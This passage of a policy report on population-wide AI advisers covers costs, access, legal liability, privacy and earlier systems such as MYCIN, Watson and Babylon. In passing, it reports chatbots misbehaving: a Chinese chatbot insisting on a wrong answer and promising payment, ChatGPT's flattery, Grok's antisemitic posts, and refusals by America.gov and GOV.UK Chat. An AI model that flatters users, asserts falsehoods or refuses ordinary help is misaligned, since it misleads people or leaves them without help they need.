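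The government's bill could rise even if tokens get cheaper. The ministry wants to give every Korean a personal agent, starting in 2027, and a single agent task in the table uses 50 times as many tokens as a day of short answers. If the price per token fell by 90% and one agent task replaced each day of short answers, the government would pay five times as much as before.

Even so, a rich country could afford these sums. Serving everyone at the ministry's ratio would take 10,400 processors, less than half of the government's stock for 2027, measured in B200s. That stock is meant for model development, research and industry, so the shortage is partly due to the government's priorities.

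### People without apps, and languages without much text

Even a free service will not reach people who cannot use it. Hardwareluxx's *AI for Everyone* reports that nearly 60% of Koreans use AI services, but only 32% of older people and low-income households do. The site does not give a source for these figures, so they are only a rough guide.

The Korean companies plan to deliver their agents through several channels. SK Telecom's group will offer agents by phone call and text message for people who have difficulty with apps or websites, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*. Kakao will put its agent inside KakaoTalk, a messenger with 49 million users, and its partner LG Uplus is adding a telephone service that requires no app. KT will build its agent into internet television.

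A telephone line would reach people an app cannot. An ordinary call might have worked in the rural Chinese pilot by Li and colleagues, where the data network was too poor for most people to finish a consultation. But a caller cannot open a link to the official page or reread the answer, so a telephone service would lose the main safeguard in GOV.UK Chat. Ten seconds of silence may also make callers think the line has gone dead. Speech recognition adds errors too. If the system transcribes £33,000 as £53,000, the rest of its advice may be wrong, so it should read important figures back to the caller.

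Users can keep a text message and show it to a relative. But a text message has little room for conditional advice, and the newer models in the triage tests tended to put their crucial advice in that form.

Disabled people benefit more from a choice of channels than from any single one. A blind person may prefer the telephone, while a deaf person needs text. Someone with dementia may need a relative to ask for them, and the adviser must then work from second-hand information. Each channel must also be tested separately with the people who depend on it, as the keyboard problem with GOV.UK Chat's links showed.

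An AI adviser usually costs more to run and is more likely to make errors in languages that were rare in its training text. The software that splits text into tokens tends to cut words in these languages into more pieces, so the same answer uses more tokens, takes longer and costs more. Falling prices will help with the cost but much less with quality, because a model trained on little text in a language is less likely to have learned its idioms or the names its speakers use for illnesses and benefits. Retrieval cannot make up for this if the government has never published the guidance in that language.

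Korean is much better placed than most languages, since it has a large written record and several companies building models for it. SK Telecom's chief executive claims a clear advantage in learning the language and local habits. A small country with several minority languages could rent the same processors at the same price and still offer some of its citizens a worse adviser. It would need to test the adviser in each language separately.

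### Costs that cheaper processors will not lower

Many people also need someone to show them how to use the service. South Korea spends 41.1 billion won on 69 AI learning centres and plans to have 229 by 2029, according to SBS's *김현 "AI 디지털배움터에 411억 투입…구체적 점검 시스템 필요* (2026). Much of the teaching still covers basics such as smartphones and self-service kiosks. At the current average of about 600 million won per centre, 229 centres would cost 136 billion won, more than half of the planned AI for All budget. The cost could be lower because some of the current money pays for equipment and converting older classrooms, and because Bae has agreed to review the expansion.

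Keeping the answers accurate is another ongoing expense. Money Today (2026) reports the government's view that generative AI, unlike an ordinary information system, needs continuous management after it is built. Staff have to update the data when a law or guideline changes, and they must keep improving the model to maintain its accuracy. AI can do some of this work, but a person still has to decide what an ambiguous new rule means and take responsibility for the decision.

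If 10 million daily users each asked four questions and staff checked one answer in a thousand, they would have 40,000 answers to read every day. At five minutes per answer, this would take about 580 full-time staff working five days a week. If each employee cost 50 million won a year, the bill would be 29 billion won, almost all of the 30 billion that the government plans to give the three groups for running costs. Cheaper tokens would not reduce this bill, and if they led people to ask more questions, checking the same share of answers would require more staff.

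## Liability, privacy and control over what the adviser says

South Korea's published budget plan for AI for All includes no separate sum to compensate people who follow wrong advice and lose money or fall ill. Users bear these losses themselves unless the law makes the operator or the developer compensate them.

### Who answers for a chatbot's mistakes

In the best-known early case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered the airline to pay Jake Moffatt, a passenger its chatbot had misled about its bereavement discount. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

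Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded the customer C$812.02, including interest and fees. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. If higher courts agree, operators will not escape liability just by linking to the source.

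DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a similar ruling by the higher regional court in Hamm, Germany. A clinic's chatbot had wrongly described the clinic's two managing doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. The clinic's website had never made that claim, according to the judgment text from Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation. The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claim but allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court. A 2025 California law bars companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

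In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled against a user who had sued the developer of a general chatbot. According to Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, the chatbot had given a wrong address for a university campus, insisted that it was right, and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court held that this promise did not bind the company. It also classed generative AI as a service rather than a product, so users must prove that the provider was at fault. Clear warnings and safeguards such as retrieval-augmented generation help the provider's defence. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* adds that the user had shown no harm, and that the court feared strict liability would hinder innovation.

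The Canadian and Chinese results differ partly because the facts were different. Moffatt had a measurable loss and had asked an airline about its own fares, while the Chinese user had no proven loss and had asked about a university unconnected with the chatbot's developer. As in the Chinese case, most questions to a population-wide adviser would be about other organisations' rules.

German courts have gone further in protecting people described in AI answers. In May 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to fraud. The judgment, LG München I (2026), treats the summaries as Google's own content and denies Google the legal protection given to companies that host other people's content. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* reports that a court in Aachen followed this reasoning in September, while a Berlin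 court had treated the summaries as a new kind of search result. Google settled the Munich case before a higher court could rule. None of these plaintiffs had followed bad advice, so the rulings help a user like Lucy only indirectly.

Klaus Elmfelt's case is closer to her position. Elmfelt, a 60-year-old Dane, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco in November 2026, alleging that ChatGPT assured him that Danish law let him withhold his rent without risking eviction, and drafted the letter to his landlord. After three months without paying rent, he lost his home and slept outdoors, according to Proto Thema's *ChatGPT*. No court has yet examined these claims. If they are true, his loss is much easier to prove than the Chinese user's, but the court would still have to decide whether it was reasonable to rely on a general chatbot for legal advice.

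### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) will remove the need to prove fault in some of these cases. It covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that a product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the damage. Software counts as a product even if it runs in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive also covers free products and those made for a publicly funded service, and a company cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability.

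Usually only the developer has the records that would explain a chatbot's mistake. Courts will therefore be able to order disclosure, and to presume the product was defective if the company does not comply, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). A company can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

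The directive compensates people for only some kinds of harm, as these invented examples show.

| What goes wrong | Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot tells someone having an asthma attack to wait a day | Injury | Perhaps, if a wrong answer counts as a defect in the software |
| A chatbot says a gift of a house is tax-free | A tax bill | No, because the loss is purely financial |
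| An agent deletes a family's photos while tidying an account | Destroyed data | Probably |
| A chatbot reveals a user's debts to an employer | Loss of privacy | No, although data protection law may apply |

Most mistakes about benefits, tax and pensions would be like the second example. Banks can also use contracts to make customers bear such losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear any losses its AI agent causes.

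The first example is uncertain because the directive treats software, but not information, as a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. A reader had a toxic reaction after following the paper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the column should have said minutes. A chatbot's developer could argue that a wrong dose in an answer is no different. The injured user could reply that a newspaper only carries what a columnist wrote, whereas a chatbot's software generates the answer, so a wrong answer is a failure of the software itself. Until a court decides, it is unclear whether the new rules cover advice, the main thing an adviser provides. An agent that deletes photos is a much clearer case, so companies may face stricter liability for their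 systems' actions than for their advice.

Chatbots already on the market stay under the old directive until their developers modify them substantially, and lawyers will no doubt argue about which model updates count as substantial. Member states are also unevenly prepared. On 4 December Ireland had still not published a draft law, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes Spain as at an early stage. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting on similar rules until January 2027 and expects to report late that year. For now, an English court would probably ask the same questions as the Canadian tribunal. But Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows how much supervision of a chatbot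 is reasonable or which disclaimers would work.

The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new one in October. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act is already a full rulebook. But according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, the Act puts chatbots in a limited-risk class with mainly transparency duties, so it does little to ensure that their advice is right. Italy has passed its own rules, and since 30 September 2026 its courts can presume that an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise, and victims can sue the defendant's insurer directly.

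### Relying on a government's answer

According to Which?, someone who acts on a wrong tax answer from GOV.UK Chat still owes the right amount of tax and may also face a penalty. HMRC sometimes has to honour its own incorrect advice, but only if the taxpayer could reasonably expect it to and would otherwise suffer serious detriment. According to ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants, the taxpayer also needs evidence of the advice, such as a printout of a webchat.

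These conditions would be hard to meet with an answer from GOV.UK Chat. The government tells users to check the linked guidance before they decide anything, so it could argue that relying on the answer alone was unreasonable. The Canadian tribunal rejected much the same argument from an airline. A citizen misled by a tax chatbot may therefore have less protection than a passenger misled by an airline's chatbot, even though the citizen cannot choose a different tax authority.

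American law is stricter still. Charles Richmond, a retired navy welder, lost six months of disability benefits because a government office had given him an outdated rule about how much he could earn. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that he could not recover the money, because courts cannot order payments that Congress has not authorised. Someone who lost a benefit because America.gov gave them an outdated rule would probably be unable to recover it either.

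Writing in TechRadar about South Korea's service, Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI testing company RAIDS AI, asked whether the government that commissioned it, the company that built it, or both would be responsible for harm. A government could settle this before launch by promising not to penalise anyone who follows a recorded answer from its chatbot. This would cost little if the answers were good, and the number of claims would be a useful measure of how often they were bad.

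### When information becomes professional advice

In many countries only licensed people may practise law or medicine. This is difficult for a chatbot because it can move from general information to advice about one person's case in a single reply. In 2011 a federal court in Missouri considered a simpler case involving LegalZoom, a website that sells legal documents. The court accepted that anyone may sell blank forms but held that filling them in from a customer's answers could count as practising law. By that standard, an adviser would need a licence for nearly everything that makes it useful to Lucy.

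American courts now have to apply these old rules to chatbots. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence. According to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, the insurer says the chatbot pushed a woman who had settled a disability claim to breach the settlement and file dozens of pointless motions. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI told Law360 that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever" (*ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*). In July a Florida pastor brought a similar case about medicine, alleging that ChatGPT's recommendations delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lung, according to MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis* (2026).

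Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, though therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes. New York legislators were considering a broader bill in March 2026 that would stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

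Supporters of such rules can point out that licensed therapists have not only proven their knowledge but also have duties to their clients, answer to a disciplinary body and can lose the right to work. The main argument against the rules is that many people who consult a chatbot have no professional to go to. In the Gallup survey, a third of the poorest users had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, and a ban would not make that visit cheaper.

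In Britain, a financial firm with permission to give targeted support can suggest a course of action designed for a group of people in similar circumstances, without the full and expensive assessment that individual advice requires. For example, a pension company's chatbot could warn people who are withdrawing money unusually fast that they might run out. Customers can complain to an ombudsman if the firm handles this badly. The rules are a compromise. A suggestion designed for a group will not suit everyone in it, but few people pay for individual advice.

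A general chatbot can answer the same pension question without that permission, if the regulator is right that its users are not receiving regulated advice. Lucy could then complain to an ombudsman about a cautious suggestion from her pension company, but would have nowhere to take a complaint about a more personal recommendation from ChatGPT. Because the stricter rules apply to the firm that is easier to hold to account, regulated firms have a reason to say less and their customers have a reason to ask elsewhere.

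### What happens to what people tell it

An adviser that asks good questions collects a lot of private information. GOV.UK Chat, for example, would have had to ask about the user's savings to answer the question about the £33,000 pension properly.

A lawyer can normally keep conversations with a client secret, even from a court. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled that conversations with Claude have no such protection. Prosecutors had accused Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Before his arrest, he had used Claude to work out possible defences, and the FBI found about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home.

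Rakoff gave three reasons why lawyer-client privilege did not apply. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to use conversations for training and to disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Third, his lawyers had not told him to consult Claude, whose answers state that it cannot give formal legal advice. Rakoff thought the result might have been different if they had told him to. He also held that sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

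AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* reports that another federal court, in Michigan, protected the AI materials of a woman who was representing herself, because AI programs "are tools, not persons". The court relied on the separate protection for material that people prepare for a lawsuit. So the protection may depend on whether someone has a lawyer, and it covers only legal disputes, which few people expect when they start asking questions.

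Medical conversations with chatbots have a similar gap in legal protection. The American health privacy law, HIPAA, binds doctors, hospitals and insurers but generally not a company whose chatbot people consult on their own. European data protection law applies to such companies and treats health data as especially sensitive, but it does not give these conversations the professional secrecy of a conversation with a doctor.

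South Korea's science ministry expects the companies behind AI for All to find sources of revenue and has suggested, for example, using data from people's prompts, according to TechRadar. In the same article, John Park of the AI company AGI, Inc. argues that what people disclose to claim benefits should stay separate from advertising, commercial profiling and model training. This separation matters for the quality of the advice as well as for privacy, because a person who suspects that an insurer might learn about a lump will not mention it to the adviser. Missing information was already one of the main problems in the Oxford trial, even though the participants had nothing to hide.

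Deleting conversations quickly would protect users' privacy, but it would also destroy the evidence they need if the advice was wrong. An operator could instead give each user a signed copy of the conversation and delete its own. Lucy could then prove what the adviser told her about her heating payment without the operator keeping a permanent record of her income.

### Who can shape the answers

The operator of a population-wide adviser could influence millions of decisions by changing a few lines of instructions. America.gov's sudden refusals to discuss some of President Trump's claims show how hard it is for outsiders to tell a political decision from a technical fault. Companies also have financial motives. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026 and promised that the ads would not influence answers. Even if OpenAI keeps that promise, ad revenue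 gives it a reason to prolong conversations. A bank's or insurer's adviser might describe the company's products accurately but not mention a cheaper alternative.

One proposed safeguard is to publish the adviser's written instructions. xAI has published those for its chatbot Grok since May 2025, when an unauthorised change made it bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. When Grok began posting antisemitic messages that July, outsiders could immediately see that xAI had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company removed that line, but later blamed a different set of instructions in outdated code. Publication gave critics a quick lead but did not prevent the fault or fully explain it. It would not have helped with ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, which came from training rather than written instructions.

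The evidence that outside audits find errors is better. Within a month of GOV.UK Chat's launch, LITRG found its mistake about giving away a house, and testers of election advice found large differences between chatbots. But operators may not fix the errors that audits find. New York's MyCity chatbot stayed online for almost two years after reporters exposed its illegal advice. Auditors would be more effective if they could read real conversations and make an operator withdraw a faulty answer, but reading conversations conflicts with privacy.

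Letting people choose their provider might limit the influence of any one company or government. South Koreans will be able to choose between three groups, and people who distrust America.gov can ask a commercial chatbot. But users can only choose a provider for its good advice if they can recognise good advice, and in experiments they preferred the chatbot that flattered them. Competition for users could therefore make the advice worse unless somebody publishes comparable results on accuracy. Switching providers also doesn't help with errors that rival models share.

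### Needless delay or the price of dependability

The case against strict rules is strongest for a free service, because the operator would pay for its mistakes without earning anything from its good answers. If one answer in 10,000 contains an error that costs the user £2,000, the expected loss is 20p per answer, or £292 a year for someone who asks four questions a day. That is roughly 20 times the $18 a year that South Korea plans to spend on each daily user. An operator that had to pay these losses in full would probably stop answering questions about tax, health and money, even if those answers brought the average user £500 a year in benefits they would otherwise have missed.

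But if the operator isn't liable for the £292 loss, users bear it, and the operator has less reason to spend money on preventing it. Liability would cost less if the service were more reliable. Reducing serious errors to one in a million answers would cut the loss to about £3 a year, which a government could easily afford to compensate.

There is little evidence so far that these rules have kept AI advice from the public. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, although the law on liability for its mistakes is unsettled almost everywhere. Governments have been more cautious. GOV.UK Chat, which refuses to give advice, is the clearest example of people asking for help and not getting it. Nobody has measured how much people lose from such refusals.

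Some evidence suggests that liability gets errors corrected. In the Aachen case, Google's AI wrongly connected a doctor with another man's criminal proceedings. The doctor sent Google a detailed explanation in August, and in September the company replied that it would take no action. The court then ordered Google to stop or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. New York's chatbot drew only bad publicity, and its errors lasted much longer.

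These cases favour making operators liable for errors over banning whole kinds of advice. A ban on AI therapy prevents good conversations as well as harmful ones, whereas liability gives the operator a reason to fix the answers that cause harm. Full liability could still lead the operator of a free adviser to avoid the subjects in which people most need help. Some European countries address this problem for medicines through public schemes that compensate people harmed by drugs that were not defective. A government that offers an adviser to its whole population could likewise compensate people harmed by following its advice in good faith, and recover the money from the developer when the error was careless.

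## Earlier advisory and automated systems: from demonstration to service

Courts have only begun to deal with AI advice, but computer programs have given expert advice since the 1970s. The best-known ones ran into trouble even without court rulings against them. Their history and the much fuller record of self-driving cars give some idea of how long it takes to turn a good demonstration into a dependable service.

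### MYCIN

MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. The doctor answered a series of questions, and the program applied several hundred if-then rules that its builders had collected from specialists.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested MYCIN on ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. Five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student prescribed for the same patients. Including MYCIN's choice and the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions. Eight outside specialists rated all 100 without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

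The raters accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five specialists and 30% for the student. The best specialist got 62.5%, only two fewer approvals out of 80, so MYCIN did about as well as the best specialist. Both MYCIN and the patients' own doctors covered every treatable infection, but the doctors often prescribed more drugs than necessary.

Even so, MYCIN never entered routine use. Its builders explain why in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. A doctor who wanted advice had to find a free terminal, log on and answer questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the shared research machine was busy, this could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most doctors were satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics and had little reason to spend that long. Funding was also hard to find, two of the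 project's medical experts were leaving, and the builders preferred to start on a better design. They stopped active work in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made much of the program's knowledge outdated.

The blinded test could not have revealed the main obstacle, because the researchers ran MYCIN from case summaries prepared in advance, so no busy doctor had to type anything.

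The builders did better with ONCOCIN, a program that helped doctors manage chemotherapy. They first studied how the clinic worked, then designed the program to replace a form that doctors filled in by hand. Doctors needed half an hour to learn it and five to seven minutes to use it. Design began in July 1979, and Stanford's cancer clinic had the program in limited use by May 1981. This was fast, but ONCOCIN had a narrow task, written treatment plans to follow and only one clinic to serve.

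Blinded comparisons of antibiotic advice still produce results like MYCIN's. *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists* reports a 2026 test in Lima, Peru, in which doctors agreed with an AI system's first choice about half the time. An outside panel preferred the system's choice in most of the disagreements. Like Yu and colleagues' 1979 paper, the study ends with a call for research on what happens when doctors use the system with patients.

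### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson computer beat two human champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. By 2014 the company was selling Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT that appeared in Scientific American, reports that a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, told the system how they would treat patients with particular characteristics. Its recommendations were therefore based on those doctors' preferences rather than on data about which patients survived. For each new patient, it sorted the possible treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended.

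Most published studies measured how often Watson agreed with local doctors. Wu, Aseem and colleagues reviewed 26 such studies in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (2026) and found agreement ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement tended to be lower for older patients, for advanced cancers, and where hospitals could not offer the treatments Watson recommended. A Danish hospital found agreement of about 33% and decided not to buy the system.

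Even perfect agreement with doctors would have shown only that Watson could reproduce what they already did. When STAT visited a Florida hospital, Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen for a 73-year-old lung cancer patient that the oncologists had already chosen. No independent study had tested whether patients did better with Watson. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, replied that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either. But jumping without a parachute is known to be deadly, whereas patients treated without Watson would still have had an oncologist.

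Keeping the advice current was also difficult. IBM and the New York doctors needed nearly six years to cover seven kinds of cancer. When a conference presentation changed the standard treatment for metastatic lung cancer within a week, they could not update Watson nearly as fast. The MD Anderson hospital in Houston spent more than three years and $60 million on its own Watson adviser before giving up. Its team had struggled to get Watson to process the abbreviations, errors and shorthand in medical records. Cancer specialists at the University of North Carolina also struggled with a Watson product for genetic data. Norman Sharpless, who had led their centre, said the work had turned out to be "really, really hard", according to Advisory Board (2021).

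In 2018 STAT reported on internal documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to Fortune (2018), the examples were two years old and had harmed no patients, and IBM disputed the account. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics assets of its health business, reportedly for more than $1 billion. *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* (Ridley, 2022) reports that the sale excluded Watson's core AI technology.

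Some of these obstacles have since shrunk. Current language models handle messy notes well, and retrieval can bring in a new guideline as soon as it is published. But better models do not make up for the missing trials or for treatments that a local hospital cannot provide.

Less ambitious systems sometimes did more good. Wu and colleagues describe OncoDoc2, a French program that led breast cancer teams through official guidelines as a decision tree. After its introduction, the share of decisions that followed the guidelines rose from 79.2% to 93.4%, although other changes may have contributed.

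### Babylon Health

Babylon Health, a London company that Ali Parsa founded in 2013, offered a medical adviser directly to the public. Its symptom checker asked questions, estimated the probability of each disease, and recommended the level of care with the lowest expected harm, while penalizing needless urgency. Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019) reported that in a 2017 comparison of several such apps, it did worst at identifying common illnesses such as asthma and shingles.

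According to Sifted's *The rise — and fall — of Babylon* (2023), Parsa announced a year later that the chatbot had scored 81% on a medical exam for which the average doctor's mark was 72%. The company's own paper does not support that comparison, because in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2018), Razzaki, Baker and colleagues give 72% as the average pass mark, not the average doctor's mark. They also counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the software's first three suggestions, which happened in 13 of 15 sample questions for one part of the exam (87%) and 27 of 36 for another (75%). Those two percentages average 81%, but the combined score of 40 out of 51 is only 78%.

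The paper's main experiment was more informative. General practitioners (GPs) acted out 100 written cases, and the software and seven other GPs questioned them. The software listed the right condition in 80.0% of cases, and the GPs in 83.9%. Its triage advice was safe, meaning at least as urgent as an independent judge required, in 97.0% of cases, compared with 93.1% for the GPs. The judge rated 83% of the software's lists of possible diseases "okay" or better, compared with 90.4% of the GPs' lists, but one of Babylon's own doctors rated only 52% of the software's lists that highly, compared with 84% of the GPs'.

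Hamish Fraser and two other researchers objected in *The Lancet* that doctors, not patients, had described the symptoms. They thought the system might do significantly worse than doctors in real use. Babylon's chief scientist replied that the study was never meant to show that the system would beat doctors in natural settings, according to Digital Health's *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018). The Oxford trial later confirmed that their objection matters.

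By then Babylon was already treating patients. *Deceptive Stories About Scale* (Powell, 2026) describes how its GP at Hand service became an NHS practice in 2017 and had over 51,000 patients by 2019. The NHS pays a practice a flat yearly fee per patient, about £180 in 2021, so Babylon needed the software to save doctors' time. But its patients, though younger and healthier than average, used the service more than expected. More than half had tried the symptom checker, and they did not think it replaced a consultation. The company also announced an app for 300,000 people as part of a hospital partnership in Wolverhampton, but 5,000 signed up.

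David Watkins, an NHS cancer specialist, showed that Babylon's symptom checker sent a man with chest pain to the emergency department but told a woman with identical symptoms about panic attacks and suggested she see her GP. In 2020 the company's former head of regulatory affairs said on television that nobody had assessed how well the app worked. The British regulator updated its guidance on symptom checkers that year, after the product had been in use for years.

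Investors valued Babylon at $4.2 billion in October 2021, according to The Week's *Babylon Health*. The company went bankrupt in 2023 because it spent more than it earned, not because anyone had established how often its advice was wrong.

A medical adviser can also fail by being too cautious. Baptist Health South Florida dropped an AI guide to its services, which fewer than 100 patients a month had used. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, the guide suggested urgent or emergency care in 90% of cases when more suitable options were available.

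### Self-driving cars

In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University minivan steered itself for about 98% of a 2,850-mile journey across the United States, while researchers worked the pedals and steered for the remaining roughly 50 miles. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. No entrant had managed eight miles the year before. Google began its own driverless-car project in 2009.

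Developers' forecasts were too optimistic. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. The service covered part of one metropolitan area and came 25 years after the minivan's journey, 15 years after the desert race and three years after the date Brin had given.

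Waymo then expanded slowly at first and faster later. By September 2026 it was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The next month it added nearly 250 square miles across five service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that September, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). This is still only about one ride a week for every 110 Californians, and Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

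Waymo's safety record is better than anything available for AI advice. The company reports that over 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. That distance is too short to compare deaths, because American roads have about one death per 80 million miles and human drivers would have been involved in only one or two.

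A visible failure can quickly end a service, as happened with Waymo's rival Cruise. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, and the robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Counting the years

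| System | Demonstration | Opened to users | Years between | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 1979 | Never | – | Knowledge outdated within five years |
| Watson for Oncology | 2011 | 2014 | 3 | IBM agreed to sell health data assets in 2022 |
| Babylon's symptom checker | 2018 | By 2017 | Launch came first | Bankruptcy in 2023 |
| Self-driving cars | 1995 or 2005 | 2020 | 25 or 15 | Waymo in 14 cities by September 2026 |
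| GOV.UK Chat | 2023 | 2026 | 3 | Still experimental in August 2026 |

The interval between demonstration and service depends on what counts as a demonstration. Winning a quiz show was no evidence that a system could advise on cancer, and driving a minivan on a motorway was little evidence that a car could handle city traffic. These cases are also famous, so they may overrepresent spectacular failures, which attract more attention than programs like OncoDoc2.

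Still, the advisers that launched did so within about three years of a demonstration, or even before it, while self-driving cars took at least 15. Only the cars then produced strong evidence that they were safer than the human alternative. Much of the work of making an adviser dependable comes after launch, so an early launch date is a poor guide to when people can rely on it.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

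Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a general explanation for such delays in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that even transformative AI will change society slowly, as electricity did, because spreading a technology takes much longer than inventing it. Slides that Narayanan prepared for a World Bank conference divide the process into four stages, each with its own kind of evidence. Benchmarks measure only the first stage, the development of new methods. Experiments show whether products help their users, surveys measure early adoption, and economic statistics eventually show whether organisations have adapted.

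Three things slow the later stages. Where mistakes can kill, organisations need evidence from real use before they extend a system, and that evidence accumulates slowly. Waymo's gradual expansion fits this explanation. Organisations also have to change how they work, and MYCIN's failure fits this one. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to rearrange floors laid out around a single steam-driven shaft. Laws and professional rules also change slowly, though law mattered less to the early advisers. Britain's loose rules even let Babylon move faster than its evidence justified.

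Radiology, a popular example of slow change, shows that AI did not replace radiologists, but it does not show that hospitals were slow to adopt AI. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now employs 55% more radiologists than it did then, but it also uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology.

Chatbots, by contrast, need no new factories or vehicles. Anyone with a phone could use ChatGPT on the day it launched, and it passed a billion users in less than four years. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, compared with about 20% for personal computers three years after the IBM PC went on sale.

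Narayanan and Kapoor respond that computers were expensive, and that trying a chatbot is different from depending on one. According to Narayanan's slides, the 40% of adults who used generative AI did so for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. In a 40-hour week, this is 12 to 84 minutes per worker. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, total labour productivity rises by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. According to daily.dev's summary of a later guide to their essay, they maintain that meaningful integration takes time even when people get access instantly.

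Narayanan and Kapoor's answer works better for offices than for personal advice. Those estimates date from 2024, and use has grown since then. More importantly, hours are a poor measure of how much advice matters. Someone who asks a chatbot whether chest pain can wait until Monday may spend two minutes on the most important decision of the year. People also didn't have to wait for a hospital or ministry to reorganise before they began asking. Their account is much better at explaining why GOV.UK Chat still cannot access anyone's tax record than why millions of Americans recently skipped a doctor's visit because of AI advice.

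*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a different objection, that even if the effects may arrive gradually at first, this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because two technologies can spread at the same speed and have very different effects. It also limits how much we can predict from the cases in the table. A team of doctors and engineers had to train Watson on each cancer, whereas a new language model can give better advice on hundreds of subjects at once.

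### How far the comparisons apply to an adviser

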